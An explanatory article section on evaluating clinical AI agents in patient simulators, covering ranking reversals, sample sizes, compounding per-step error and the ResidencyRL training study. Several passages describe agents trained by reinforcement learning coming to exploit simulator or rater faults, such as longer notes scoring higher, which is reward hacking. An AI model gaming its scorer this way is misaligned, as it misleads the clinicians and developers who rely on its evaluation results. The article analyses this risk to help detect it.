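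When agents differ on more than one treatment, the ranking can reverse even if the simulator has every sign right. Suppose all patients need both antibiotics and a vasopressor, and the benefits add up. Agent C gives antibiotics to 90% of patients and the vasopressor to 60%, while agent D gives them to 70% and 90%. If antibiotics save 5 patients in 100 and the vasopressor saves 2, C is ahead by

$$0.2 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.4 \text{ points}.$$

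If the simulator doubles the vasopressor's benefit to 4, the result is $0.2 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.2$, and D scores higher. Real agents differ on dozens of treatments, so the relative sizes of the effects matter as well as their direction.

Detecting small differences also takes many patients. At a death rate of about 20%, a study needs roughly 11,000 independent patients per agent for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 percentage points. Running each of the 120 patients in Yuan's experiments a hundred times would not provide that many independent patients, because repeated runs of one case share its diagnosis and rules. Pairing the runs would reduce the number needed.

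A simulator that can generate new patients can supply 11,000 of them more easily than a trial can. But even with a million patients per agent, the simulator that exaggerates the benefit would put A's lead at 4.5 points, give or take 0.1, when the true lead is 1.5. The exaggeration also makes the study look easier to run, because detecting a 4.5-point difference at those death rates takes only about 800 patients per agent.

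### How errors grow with the number of steps

Most agents make a series of decisions, so an evaluator needs to know how a small error at each step affects the final outcome. A result in the theory of reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma of Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, gives an upper limit. Let $T$ be the true transition rule and $\hat{T}$ the simulator's, and suppose that for every patient state $s$ and every action $a$,

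$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left|\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The left side is the share of patients who go to the wrong next state. If $Y$ is an outcome between 0 and 1, such as survival, that depends on the state after $H$ steps, then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{T}}[Y(\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{T}[Y(\pi)]\,\right| \;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \;\le\; H\varepsilon.$$

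This assumes that the simulator starts with the right patients and gives the agent the right observations. It holds because we can pair each simulated patient with an initially identical real one so that, at each step, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs that still match diverge. After $H$ steps, at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$ of the pairs are still identical, and only the others can have different outcomes.

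A 1% error per step is much worse in a simulator with short steps. Over 52 hours, a simulator with four-hour steps takes 13 steps, and its death rate could be off by up to 12 percentage points. With half-hour steps, it takes 104 steps, and the death rate could be off by up to 65 points. If the score adds up a quantity at every step, such as hours of safe blood pressure, the limit on the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

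To guarantee the right ranking of A and B, whose death rates differ by 1.5 points, the simulator would have to estimate each rate to within 0.75 points. Over 13 steps, that allows an error of at most about 6 in 10,000 per step, and no learned patient model has shown accuracy close to that.

This is a worst case, and actual errors are usually smaller. Some cancel out over time, and others affect both agents equally, so they don't affect the comparison. But the condition is harder to meet than it looks, because it covers every state an agent might reach and every action it might take, including treatments that real doctors almost never gave.

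### Training an agent in the simulator that scores it

An agent new to a simulator will run into the simulator's errors more or less by accident. But training in the simulator leads the agent to do more of whatever raises its score, whether that is good medicine or an action the simulator wrongly rewards.

Suppose all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses work equally well for a patient, but the simulator's survival estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The combination with the highest simulated survival will look about 4 points better than average, although it is no better. An agent that learns to choose it gains those 4 points whenever the same simulator scores the agent, but would lose the advantage in a second simulator with unrelated errors. SepsisAgent may have learned from its simulator's errors in this way if its simulated patients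 did tolerate excess fluid too well.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a large example of training in simulation. The team, mostly at Google, trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on 57,000 generated cases. An LLM plays the patient, and a consultation can include up to 60 messages and eight uses of a documentation tool. Some cases are routine, some hide important facts, and some involve patients who are hostile or try to manipulate the agent.

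One patient, Wendi, is a 33-year-old office administrator with swollen lips. If the agent asks what medicines she takes, she says "a blood pressure pill" and gives the name only if asked directly. The name matters because certain blood pressure drugs can cause this kind of swelling.

After each consultation, an automated rater scores diagnosis, management, screening, communication, documentation and style, and subtracts points for safety errors. The training method, called group relative policy optimization, has the agent attempt the same case several times. If the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, attempt $i$ gets the weight

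$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Training makes the agent more likely to repeat choices from attempts with positive weights and less likely to repeat those from attempts with negative weights. If asking for the name of the pill leads to the right diagnosis, the agent will ask more often, which is also a good habit with real patients. But the formula reinforces any choice that raises the score, so if the rater gives long notes higher scores, or the simulated patients always reveal a secret at the second request, the agent will learn to exploit that too.

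On new cases with difficult patients, the trained agent's diagnoses met the required standard 88% of the time, up from 81% before training, and it missed 31% fewer warning signs. These cases came from the same kind of simulator as the training cases, so memorization can't explain the improvement, but the agent may have learned to exploit the simulator's faults. Asclepius has the same limitation. Its gain on critical actions was 22% on unseen patients and 25% overall, but the unseen patients deteriorated by the same rules as those used in training.

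Liévin and colleagues therefore also tested the agent outside its training environment. On a multi-visit benchmark from the AMIE project, its score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, and it improved on cases in oncology, a specialty it had never trained on. Its scores also rose on AgentClinic and another diagnostic benchmark, CRAFT-MD. Across 97 cases, clinicians who didn't know which agent was which preferred the trained one 87.6% of the time. They preferred it more often for how completely it gathered information (90.7%) than for its management plans (75.3%).

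These tests make it unlikely that the agent learned only the quirks of one simulator. They are weaker evidence about faults that several simulators share. AgentClinic also uses LLMs to play patients, for instance, and in the Oxford study LLM stand-ins did far better than real people. Liévin's group says that testing with real patients is still necessary. ResidencyRL provides no evidence about treatment effects, because the agent can talk and write notes but can't give Wendi a drug and see whether the swelling goes down.

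An agent trained in a dynamic simulator could exploit errors in how the simulator models the disease as well as the conversation. Developers who train agents this way should score them in a second simulator, built by different people from different data. Two models learned from MIMIC-IV would not be enough, because an agent could exploit the same confounding in both.
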